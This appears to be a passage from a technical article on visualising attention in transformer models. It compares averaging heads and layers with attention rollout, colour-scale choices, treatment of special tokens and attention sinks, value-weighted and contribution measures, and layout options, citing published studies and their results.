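*Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* (2025) compares taking the maximum over layers with taking the mean, in a model that predicts whether immune-cell receptors bind to protein fragments. The maximum usually worked better, though often by a small margin. In the clearest case on one measure, the maximum scored 0.55 and the mean scored 0.50, which is chance level.

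### How much heads differ

The invented example would matter little if the heads in real models mostly did the same thing. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested all 144 heads of the smaller BERT on newspaper text annotated with grammatical relations. For each word, they checked whether the other word that received the most attention, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP], was its correct grammatical partner. As a baseline, they always chose the word at the fixed distance that worked best for the relation.

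| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun and the noun before it that modifies it | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

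Head 8-10 is a real head like the specialised one in the example, except that the object attends to the verb. Words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head, and in layers 6 to 10 over half of all attention goes to that token. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the results a little, but is unlikely to inflate them by 47 percentage points.

A baseline is essential when measuring how well a head's attention matches grammatical relations. Vig and Belinkov found that the best-matching head in GPT-2 attends to the previous token. Neighbouring tokens have a 42 percent chance of being grammatically related, so this head scores well without responding to grammar.

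No single BERT head did well on all relations, so Clark and colleagues also trained a small model to combine the heads. With one learned coefficient per head and direction of attention, it found the right partner for 61 percent of words. Letting the coefficients depend on the two words raised this to 77 percent. A model that used the words and their distance but no attention reached 58 percent. The most useful head therefore depends on the words, but a mean weights all heads equally for every pair.

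Some evidence supports averaging within a layer. Clark and colleagues measured how much the heads' attention distributions differ and found that heads in the same layer are often fairly similar. Part of this similarity may come from attention to [SEP]. If two heads both give [SEP] 0.90 of their attention and put the remaining 0.10 on entirely different words, their distance on this measure is only a tenth of the maximum.

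Differences between layers are more systematic. Vig and Belinkov, again excluding attention to the first token, found that the five GPT-2 heads that attend most to determiners such as "the" are all in the first four layers, and the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three. Attention matches grammatical relations best in the middle layers and spans the longest distances in the deepest ones. Averaging over all 12 layers combines these patterns into one that may not resemble any of them.

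Heads within the same layer of GPT-2 attend over very different distances. One head in layer 5 spans 14.2 tokens on average because it connects words in repeated phrases, while grammatical relations span only 3.9. One head in layer 9 directs 43 percent of its attention to nouns, about twice the average for all heads.

Newer models have specialised heads too. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid short records in texts of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count them. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, a small set of heads spread their attention over the records. The researchers selected 32 such heads in Qwen and 6 in Gemma. Switching these off at the answer position on new prompts changed the counts by 54.5 percent of the true number in Qwen and 24.7 percent in Gemma, compared with 4.0 and 6.0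 percent for random heads from the same layers.

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) measured retrieval in two 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and found that few heads were good at it, almost all of them in the second half of the layers. A mean over the whole model combines these heads with a large majority that do something else.

### Why layers are a separate problem

The heads in one layer all read the same token vectors, but each layer changes the vectors that the next one reads. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, criticise methods that add up the attention to a position over several layers, because the position may hold a different mixture of words in each layer.

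How serious this problem is depends on how much of the original word remains in its vector. Brunner and colleagues trained a mapping from BERT's internal vectors back to the input tokens and could identify most tokens, though less reliably in later layers. A token's contribution to its own vector shrinks from layer to layer but is usually still the largest. The word labels in a viewer are therefore reasonable, but the labeled word can contribute less than half of the vector. For example, if "cat" contributes 20 percent and 40 other tokens contribute 2 percent each, "cat" is the largest contributor even though 80 percent of the vector comes from other tokens.

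Averaging over layers also misses indirect connections. If "car" attends to "red" in layer 1 and "stopped" attends to "car" in layer 2, information about "red" can reach "stopped" even though neither layer has any attention weight between the two words. To find such a connection, an analyst has to multiply weights along a path through the layers.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned this idea into a method called attention rollout. It also accounts for the residual connection, the step that adds the attention output to the vector a token already has. The method has four steps:

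1. Average the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, W.
2. Add the identity matrix, I, which has 1 where a token meets itself and 0 elsewhere. This represents the residual connection.
3. Divide by 2 so that each row sums to 1 again, which gives A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
4. Multiply the tables of successive layers, with the later layer on the left.

For "red car stopped", suppose layer 1 has two heads. One gives "red" a weight of 1.0 from "car", and the other gives it 0.6, so the mean is 0.8. "Car" puts its remaining 0.2 on itself, and the other two words attend only to themselves. In layer 2, "stopped" gives "car" a mean weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while the other two words attend only to themselves. After step 3, the tables are:

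| Attending token | red (layer 1) | car (layer 1) | stopped (layer 1) | red (layer 2) | car (layer 2) | stopped (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| stopped | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each entry of the product is a sum over paths, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) sets out. The only path from "stopped" to "red" with a weight above zero runs through "car" and contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The full row for "stopped" differs considerably between methods:

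| Method | red | car | stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 alone | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mean of the two layers | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Product without the identity matrix | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The mean shows no contribution from "red". Multiplying the original weights shows one, but wrongly makes "red" the main source of information because the calculation leaves out the information that "car" and "stopped" retain about themselves. Rollout corrects both errors.

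Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a marker for unknown words, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention from the [CLS] token. The table shows the average rank correlation over 2,000 examples.

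| Layer | Ordinary attention | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Rollout is much better in the later layers, but ordinary attention in layer 1 does almost as well as rollout at its best. Rollout's advantage also nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, after training on film-review sentiment. In the final layer, the correlation with input gradients, another measure of a token's influence, was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for ordinary attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the evaluation of rollout included no benchmark where token relevance was determined independently of the model.

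Rollout still starts by averaging the heads. In the 12-head example, the object's weight would start at 0.085 and drop to 0.042 after the halving. Abnar and Zuidema describe a variant that keeps one head separate in the layer of interest and merges heads only in the layers below, which preserves the 0.96 in the layer of interest.

The method also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally everywhere, and it leaves out the value vectors and the processing between attention steps. Its numbers are never negative, so it can't represent two paths cancelling out, although the vectors they carry might.

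A causal mask biases rollout towards the beginning of the text. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. If every head spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens, rollout for the third token gives the first one 0.32 after two layers and 0.94 after twelve. An uncorrected rollout plot of GPT-2 could therefore show a strong focus on the opening word that comes entirely from the mask.

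### Where averaging works

Unlike a single-head plot, an averaged plot doesn't require anyone to choose a head, so nobody can hand-pick one. It also smooths out the quirks of individual heads and fits on one screen.

Averaging over heads can also be accurate. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) used attention to match words with their translations. They averaged the eight heads in each decoder layer and linked each translated word to the source word with the highest mean weight. The table gives the alignment error rate in percent, where 0 means perfect agreement with human annotators. GIZA++ is a statistical word-alignment tool.

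| Method | German–English | Romanian–English | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of heads, layer 1 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 80.7 |
| Mean of heads, layer 5 | 32.6 | 33.4 | 17.0 |
| Mean of heads, layer 6 | 56.3 | 48.4 | 37.9 |
| Mean of all heads and layers | 55.8 | 38.6 | 23.2 |
| GIZA++ | 18.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 |

An error of 17.0 percent is good for attention not trained to align words. The task also suits averaging because only the top-ranked source word counts. A mean weight of 0.085 is enough if every other source word gets less, though its line would look faint in a plot.

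The choice of layer matters a great deal. Averaging all six layers gives worse results than layer 5 alone in every language pair, because the average includes three layers with errors between 73 and 95 percent. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero also averaged all the attention in a translation model and got an error of 66.5 percent for German–English (*Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, 2019).

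Even the favourable result depends on the model. When Garg and colleagues applied their layer average to a larger transformer trained on more data, the German–English error was 66.8 percent. In the opposite direction, the error was lowest, at 42.7 percent, in the fifth pass through the training data and later rose.

Results are also mixed in speech recognition. OpenAI's Whisper can use attention between words and audio to estimate when each word was spoken. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (Yeh, Meng and Tang, 2025) compares ways of choosing among the 384 heads of the medium-sized version. Estimated word endings in the TIMIT collection of recorded sentences were scored from 0 to 100, allowing an error of 50 milliseconds. Averaging the heads in the upper half of the layers scored 64.0, while the fixed set of heads that later became Whisper's default scored 41.2, so a broad average can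 beat a poor selection. But the best single head for each recording, chosen using the correct answers, scored 76.0.

The same trade-off appears when researchers use attention to search long texts. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ranked passages by how much attention they received from a question. In a test of chat histories with Llama 3.1 8B, using all heads retrieved 73.2 percent of the relevant passages. Using 16 random heads retrieved 59.8 percent, and using 16 heads chosen on separate examples retrieved 85.6 percent. The retrieval rate of an existing method that uses all heads fell from 78.2 percent with the 8B model to 45.6 percent with the 70B version, while using selected heads still retrieved 77.5 percent.

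One alternative to choosing heads is to learn how much each should count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to predict how much removing part of a text would change a model's response. They score each part as follows:

score = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head × attention to the part)

The mean is the special case in which all coefficients are equal. It worked fairly well for some models but poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini listed the lengths of three field goals from a report on an American football game. One of its heads attended strongly to the three numbers in the report, but the mean was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

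Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients by removing random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each. The weighted scores then predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that repeat such tests for every new text. This is strong evidence against equal weights, though the training takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times.

### Tools that average by default

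Some recent viewers still start with a plain average of attention over all heads and layers. The web page *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors* highlights the parts of a model's written reasoning that matter most for its answer. It takes this average, then multiplies the resulting table by itself several times to trace paths back from the answer.

Multiplying the averaged table by itself looks similar to rollout, but it discards the order of the layers. In the "red car stopped" example, doing this once gives a connection of 0.16 between "stopped" and "red". If the two layers swapped places, "stopped" would draw on "car" before "car" had drawn on "red", so no information about "red" could reach "stopped". Rollout would correctly give 0, but the averaged table would still give 0.16.

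The page compares its scores with measures from *Thought Anchors* (2025). That paper also found "receiver heads", which concentrate attention on particular sentences of the reasoning. Removing them reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. The page's table averages over heads, so it gives these heads no more weight than any others.

Cole and Grierson's viewer for Wan, an open video generator, lets users undo the averaging (*Attention of a Kiss*, 2025). It shows which parts of a video are connected with each word of the prompt. The version they used has 30 layers with 12 heads each, so every word has 360 attention maps at each step of the generation. The default display averages all 360 to keep the overview legible. A second view averages only the heads within each layer, and a third shows every head separately. In the third view, they saw that some heads focused on the main object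 and others on the background, while many maps were almost blank.

A viewer can show individual heads and layers only if it stores their maps separately, because nobody can recover 360 values from their mean. Cole and Grierson therefore ask users to choose which words to track before the video is generated. Even so, eight short videos with one to three tracked words each produced 93,840 attention videos.

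## Colour scales and what the intensity stands for

Even when a viewer keeps every head and layer separate, its developer has to decide which quantity to draw, such as the attention weight or something computed from it, and how to map that quantity to colour or opacity.

### Fixed and stretched scales

Attention weights always fall between 0 and 1, so a viewer can fix the ends of its palette at those values. A colour then stands for the same weight in every head and every text. The translation heatmaps in "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" (2014) use this fixed scale.

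A stretched scale runs from the lowest to the highest number in each panel. General plotting software does this by default. The image function of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1 before it assigns colours. seaborn, which builds on Matplotlib, also takes a heatmap's limits from the data. An analyst who plots attention patterns one at a time in either library with default settings gets a different scale for each head.

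Suppose the largest weight is 0.08 in a diffuse head and 0.98 in a focused head, and the smallest is practically 0 in both. The table shows where a weight falls on the palette, from 0 (the weakest colour) to 1 (the strongest).

| Head | Weight | Fixed scale, 0 to 1 | Stretched scale | Logarithmic scale, 0.001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Diffuse | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
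| Focused | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Focused | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

When the colour scale is stretched to fit each head's range of weights, the strongest connections in the focused and diffuse heads look the same, although the focused head's weight is 12 times as large. A weight of 0.04 gets a mid-palette colour in the diffuse head but is almost invisible in the focused one. Stretching also moves the lower limit to the head's smallest weight, which can make a head that attends almost evenly look selective. For example, if all the weights in a 50-token BERT pattern lie between 0.018 and 0.022, the whole palette covers a difference of only 0.004.

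Stretching the colour scale to the panel's own range changes nothing in a complete GPT-2 pattern, because that range is already 0 to 1. The first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, and the masked cells are 0. Stretching becomes a problem when someone crops the plot or removes the first token.

Stretching the colour scale can still be useful for long texts. A row of 500 tokens has an average weight of 0.002, which looks like background on a fixed scale. In *Add fixed_scale parameter for grid plot view*, Lenes let users choose between a fixed and a stretched scale in Hexviz, a viewer for protein language models. The scale runs from 0 to 1 unless the user unticks a box, and the help text includes a warning against comparing colours between heads when the box is unticked.

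Viewers also differ in whether strong weights appear bright or dark. Hexviz uses Matplotlib's default colours, which run from dark purple to bright yellow, so strong weights are bright. In BertViz, strong weights are dark in the head view, which has a white background by default, and bright in the model and neuron views, where the default background is black.

Shrinking a heatmap alters its colours too. When an image has fewer pixels than the pattern has cells, Matplotlib by default blends neighbouring cells to avoid jagged artefacts. If a 500-by-500 pattern is drawn in 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel covers 25 cells. Plain averaging would make a single weight of 0.98 surrounded by zeros look like about 0.04. Matplotlib's filter doesn't count all the cells equally, but it also dilutes isolated strong connections, which are often the ones an analyst is looking for.

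### Shared scales, logarithms and cut-offs

A compromise is to use one scale for the whole figure, with full intensity set to the highest weight in any of its heads. The diffuse head then looks fainter than the focused one, as it should. But the scale depends on which heads are in the figure, so adding a head with a higher maximum weight makes all the others paler.

A logarithmic scale gives equal steps of colour to equal ratios, so the step from 0.01 to 0.1 is as large as the step from 0.1 to 1. It brings out faint patterns without a separate scale for each head. It also has a direct connection to the scores from which the model computes the weights:

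ln(attention weight) = score − a constant for the attending token

Within a row, equal steps of colour therefore correspond to equal differences in score. In the "the cat sat" example, "sat" gives "cat" a weight of 0.67 and itself 0.24. The ratio of these weights is about 2.72, or e, because the scores differ by exactly 1.

A logarithmic colour scale makes small weights look more important than they are. A weight of 0.01 is a third of the way along a palette that runs from 0.001 to 1, although it multiplies the value vector by only a hundredth. Zero has no logarithm, so the developer also has to choose a lower limit, and any weight below it looks like a masked cell.

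Cut-offs remove weak connections, which makes line plots much easier to read but can make them misleading. If a token gives one word a weight of 0.12 and eleven others 0.08 each, a cut-off at 0.1 leaves a single line. The head then seems to have one target, though 88 percent of the token's attention goes elsewhere. A diffuse head with no weight above 0.08 would also disappear from the plot.

With a causal mask, the effect of the same cut-off also depends on a token's position. If a GPT-2 head spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens, the first nine tokens keep all their lines because their weights are at least 1/9. Every line disappears from the tenth token on, although the head still spreads its attention evenly.

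| Mapping | Comparison within one head | Comparison between heads in a figure | Comparison between figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 to 1 | Yes, but small weights look alike | Yes | Yes |
| Stretched for each head | Yes | Shape of the pattern only | Shape of the pattern only |
| Stretched once for all heads | Yes | Yes | Only if the limits are the same |
| Logarithmic, fixed limits | Yes, as ratios | Yes, as ratios | Yes, as ratios |
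| Cut-off at a fixed weight | Only above the cut-off | Which pairs exceed it | Which pairs exceed it |

A printed colour bar with the limits would let readers work out which of these comparisons a plot allows.

### When a few columns use up the scale

Special tokens can make the weights on other tokens hard to see on both fixed and stretched scales. If a token's attention weights are 0.90 on [SEP], 0.06 on "cat" and 0.04 on "mat", stretching the scale to a maximum of 0.90 only moves "cat" from 0.06 to 0.07 along the palette and leaves "mat" at 0.04. If most rows look like this, the heatmap has one bright column and looks empty elsewhere.

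seaborn has an option that sets the limits by quantiles of the data instead of its extremes. In a BERT text of 100 tokens, the two [SEP] columns make up 2 percent of the cells. If the upper limit is the 98th percentile, those columns get the strongest colour and the words share the rest of the palette. The words become visible, but a weight of 0.90 may then look no different from one of 0.10.

exBERT has a switch that hides the special tokens and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. Hoover and colleagues added it to make subtle patterns easier to see. It turns very different rows into the same picture:

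| [SEP] | cat | mat | "cat" after hiding [SEP] | "mat" after hiding [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 10 in the first row and by 100 in the second. In the first row, a token with only a tenth of its attention on the text now appears to attend strongly to "cat". A row that is almost entirely null attention therefore looks as strong as one in which the head attends only to words.

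In models with a causal mask, hiding a start-of-text marker creates another artefact. The first word can attend only to the marker and to itself, so after rescaling, its weight on itself becomes 1.00 in every head, even if the original weight was 0.01.

### The case for the switch

Removing a token from a softmax leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged, so the rescaled weights of 0.60 and 0.40 are exactly those the head would have produced if [SEP] had been absent and all other scores had stayed the same. They are the right weights for judging which word a head favours.

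They can also describe the head's output. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, studied attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean. If the value vector of the sink is close to zero, then

head's output ≈ (1 − weight on the sink) × sum of (rescaled weight × value vector)

In the first row of the table, the head's output is 0.10 times a mixture of 60 percent "cat" and 40 percent "mat". exBERT's switch keeps the mixture and drops the factor of 0.10. A viewer could show both by printing the factor beside each row or fading the row accordingly. The average of this factor over many tokens indicates how active a head is. Fu and colleagues use it to show that some heads in Llama 3.1 8B are consistently active while many others contribute little.

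The approximation fails if the sink has a large value vector. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate a head's output at many positions, so hiding it would remove the head's main contribution from the plot.

The switch for special tokens can also miss the column that causes the problem. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that the first token can be a sink even if it isn't a special token. If a text begins with an ordinary word, the switch leaves that word's column in place. It also leaves the columns for commas and full stops, which BERT attends to heavily.

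Some newer models lack these bright columns. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, which absorbs unneeded attention but does not correspond to any token. With a learned score of 3, "sat" in the earlier example would give "the" 0.03, "cat" 0.24 and itself 0.09. These weights sum to 0.36, and the other 0.64 has no column in the plot. A viewer that rescales such rows to sum to 1 has the same effect as exBERT's switch, but the user has not chosen it.

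Alibaba's Qwen3-Next multiplies each attention head's output by a separate number between 0 and 1, called a gate. The attention weights still sum to 1, and a plot of them doesn't show the gates, so a head with a striking pattern may have its output scaled down to almost nothing.

### Multiplying the weight by the size of the vector

Instead of hiding [SEP], a viewer can draw a quantity that is small when a token contributes little. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed one in 2020:

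value-weighted attention = attention weight × length of the transformed value vector

The transformed vector is the value vector after the head's output matrix, the last multiplication before the heads' results are added together. The lengths in this example are invented:

| Attended token | Attention weight | Weight after hiding [SEP] | Length of transformed vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
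| [SEP] | 0.90 | – | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| cat | 0.06 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.24 |
| mat | 0.04 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.12 |

"Cat" now scores higher than [SEP], and no token is hidden. The words' values also stay low, so the row doesn't look as strong as one in which "cat" receives all the attention and scores 4.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the measure on the smaller BERT with 992 Wikipedia extracts. In one head, the longest transformed vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Special tokens and punctuation receive very large attention weights but contributed little by the new measure. The table gives the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its vector.

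| Token | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The strong negative correlation for [SEP] supports the view that attention to it is often null. For ordinary words, the attention weight is almost unrelated to the vector length. Common words also had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of frequent words by shortening their vectors, which attention plots don't show.

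The second test was word alignment in a German-to-English translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues linked each English word to the German word with the highest value and compared the links with human annotations. They also varied the English word. When the decoder has just read "a" and is about to write "student", its attention can be matched either with the word it will write or with the word it has read. These are the error rates in percent, averaged over five training runs, for the best layer in each case:

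| English word to align | Attention weights | Value-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| The word the decoder writes next | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word the decoder has just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |

On the same test, the statistical tools GIZA++ and fast_align had error rates of 21.0 and 28.4 percent. Changing the word lowered the error by 16 to 18 points, compared with 5 to 6 for including the vectors, so a large part of the apparent weakness of attention came from reading it one position off.

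For these alignments, Kobayashi and colleagues summed the heads' weighted vectors and then measured the length of the result. Unlike a mean of attention weights, this accounts for the different vector each head produces from the same word.

Value-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the length of a vector, so its colour scale has no natural maximum. AMICI, software that analyses attention between neighbouring cells in biological tissue, plots ordinary weights on an axis from 0 to 1 but ends the axis at the highest value in the data for weighted versions. Its "value-weighted" option uses the length of the value vector before the output matrix is applied, and its "info-weighted" option uses the length afterwards. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure corresponds to the "info-weighted" option, so readers can't tell from the label "value-weighted" alone which quantity a plot shows.

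### Later results on sinks and direction

The short vectors also appear in newer models. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found them at the start-of-text token of Llama 3.1 8B. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, across models of different designs and sizes, the first token's value vector is typically 5 to 30 percent as long as an ordinary token's in the same head.

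Length alone leaves out direction, however. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, yet value-weighted attention draws both as strong. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each token's vector points in the direction of the output:

contribution weight = attention weight × (length of transformed vector / length of output) × cosine similarity between the two

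Contribution weights sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. To compare the measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the transformed vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. If a measure is good, zeroing the vectors of the tokens it ranks highest should make the predictions much worse, and zeroing those of the lowest-ranked tokens should have little effect.

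In all four models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, attention weights performed worst, value-weighted attention was better and contribution weights were best. The removal excluded attention sinks because they would have distorted the comparison. Kobayashi and colleagues' correction was therefore worthwhile, but adding direction brought the largest improvement.

The role of the sink is less settled. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank it towards zero, predictions steadily got worse. They conclude that the sink cancels the effect of many small weights on other tokens. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, report a negligible loss of performance after setting the first token's value vector to zero. The experiments may differ in the models,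 layers or tests used, and a steady decline can be small. Until someone reconciles the results, it is safer to describe attention to the first token as mostly null than to assume it does nothing.

A palette that includes negative numbers needs a neutral colour at 0. In an example from Matplotlib, a red and blue palette running from −1 to 1 has white at 0. If the software instead stretches the scale to contributions between −0.46 and 0.77, white falls at about 0.16, and a token with a small positive contribution gets the colour meant for negative ones.

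### The LM Transparency Tool

Value-weighted attention still gives a number for every head and every pair of tokens. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer that draws only the connections that matter for a selected prediction. It shows the model as a graph whose nodes are token vectors at successive layers and whose lines are attention between them.

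The selection method comes from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*. It starts at the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, and works backwards:

1. Write the vector as a sum of its parts. After an attention step, these are the vector the token already had and one weighted, transformed vector for each head and attended token.
2. Compute each part's importance, which is its share of the total closeness to the sum.
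3. Keep the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold.
4. Repeat the procedure for the vectors at the other end of those connections.

The closeness of a part z to the sum y is

closeness = |y| − |z − y|, or 0 if this is negative

where |y| means the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. The measure can disagree sharply with the others. This invented example has one head and three tokens, and leaves out the vector the token already had. The weighted vectors add up to (0.4, 0.6).

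| Attended token | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Weight × length | Contribution weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | (−2, 0) | 0.6 | −0.46 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | (0, 3) | 0.6 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

B cancels most of A's vector. Value-weighted attention gives B and C equal scores, and contribution weights still rank A first. Ferrando and Voita's measure gives all the importance to C, because A's vector overshoots the output by too much to count as close to it. The tool would therefore draw a line only to C, which has the lowest attention weight of the three. Real vectors are much longer, and such extreme disagreement may be rare, but the viewer still uses one particular definition of "important".

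Ferrando and Voita tested the method on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". It found largely the same responsible heads that earlier researchers had found with interventions, and took 5 seconds instead of 8 minutes for a batch of 50 examples. It also selected several heads that are active in almost any sentence, including some that attend to the previous token. These heads disappear when one subtracts the results for similar sentences with three different names. A line in the graph therefore indicates a contribution to the prediction, but that contribution may be unrelated to working out who received the drink.

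Users can change the threshold to make the graph denser or sparser. Clicking on a line shows which head is mainly responsible for it, and selecting a head displays its attention pattern next to a map of its contributions. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, but the contributions sum to the head's importance at that step, so a head with a vivid attention pattern can have an almost empty contribution map. Tufanov and colleagues show the two together so that users can notice this.

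Like any cut-off, the threshold can remove many small contributions that add up to a large one. In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita remove weak connections within each head, rescale the rest and then add up the heads. If 12 heads each contribute 0.03 to the same pair of tokens, a threshold of 0.04 deletes all of them, although they add up to 0.36, nine times the threshold. Ferrando and Voita did not notice significant differences when they applied the threshold after adding up the heads, but a user who suspects that several heads share a task can lower the threshold and see whether the missing line appears.

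## Token layout, word pieces and long texts

While colour determines how strong a connection looks, the position of the tokens affects which patterns are easy to notice and how much readable text fits on a screen.

### One head in five layouts

Suppose a model with a causal mask reads "rain fell all night", and one of its heads mostly attends to the previous token:

| Attending token | rain | fell | all | night |
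|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fell | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| all | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| night | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A matrix plot shades the cells of this table. Apart from the 1.00 in the corner, which the mask forces, the strong weights form a line just below the main diagonal. A two-column plot shows them as three parallel lines that each rise by one row. An arc plot prints the text once and joins the words with curves, so the head appears as a row of three small arches. A radial plot places the words around a circle, and the strong connections run along its edge.

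A viewer can show attention in running text without drawing lines. It prints the passage as usual and shades each word, for example by the highest weight the word receives. "Rain" then gets 1.00, "fell" and "all" get 0.80, and "night" gets 0.10. Most of the text is dark, and the user can't tell that the head follows word order until they point at "night" and see only "all" stand out.

The ranking changes for a head in which every token attends to the first one:

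| Layout | Previous-token head | Head that attends to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Diagonal line | Dark first column |
| Two columns | Parallel slanted lines | Fan closing at the top right |
| Arcs | Row of small arches | Ever wider arches that all end at the first word |
| Radial graph | Short lines along the edge | Lines from one point to all the others |
| Running text | Nearly everything dark | One dark word |

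Arc and radial plots show each token only once, so the connection from A to B and the one from B to A share a line unless arrowheads or colours distinguish them. This can make the direction unclear for BERT, where attention runs both ways, but not for GPT-2, where it can only run backwards. A token's attention to itself needs a loop in these layouts, and a viewer that draws no loops hides it.

Line plots also make distant connections more prominent. With rows 20 pixels high and the 150-pixel gap of Jones's script, a line between tokens in the same row is 150 pixels long, while a line between tokens 30 rows apart is about 620 pixels long and uses about four times as much ink for the same weight. In a matrix, every pair of tokens gets a cell of the same size.

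For long texts, running text is far ahead. A screen 1,080 pixels high has room for 54 lines at 20 pixels each. That is 54 tokens in a two-column plot or in a matrix with readable labels. If each line of running text holds 20 tokens, the same screen shows 1,080. Scrolling helps the other layouts less than one might expect, because the two ends of a connection may never be visible together. (Memory sets a separate limit on long texts.)

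### Reading experiments with general networks

Visualisation researchers have tested some of these layouts on networks unrelated to attention. The influential *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) compared matrices with node-link diagrams, which show each node once and draw the connections as lines, like the radial plot above. The experiment used random networks of 20, 50 or 100 nodes.

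Participants had seven tasks, such as estimating the number of connections, finding the most connected node and finding a path between two nodes. With more than 20 nodes, they did better with matrices on most tasks. Only path finding consistently went better with node-link diagrams. Fekete (2014), in *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs*, attributes the advantage of matrices to their lack of crossing lines and overlapping nodes, but adds that they are less familiar and take up more space.

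A later study gave matrices less support. *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, by Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, tested 864 people online with two real networks, one of cooking ingredients and one of airports. On ten tasks about connections, node-link users were more accurate in five and less accurate in three. These networks were larger than Ghoniem's but sparser, which may explain part of the difference. An unfiltered attention pattern is denser than any network in either study, since every token has some weight on every token it can attend to, and this favours a matrix. The case for a matrix is much weaker if a cut-off leaves only one or two lines per token.

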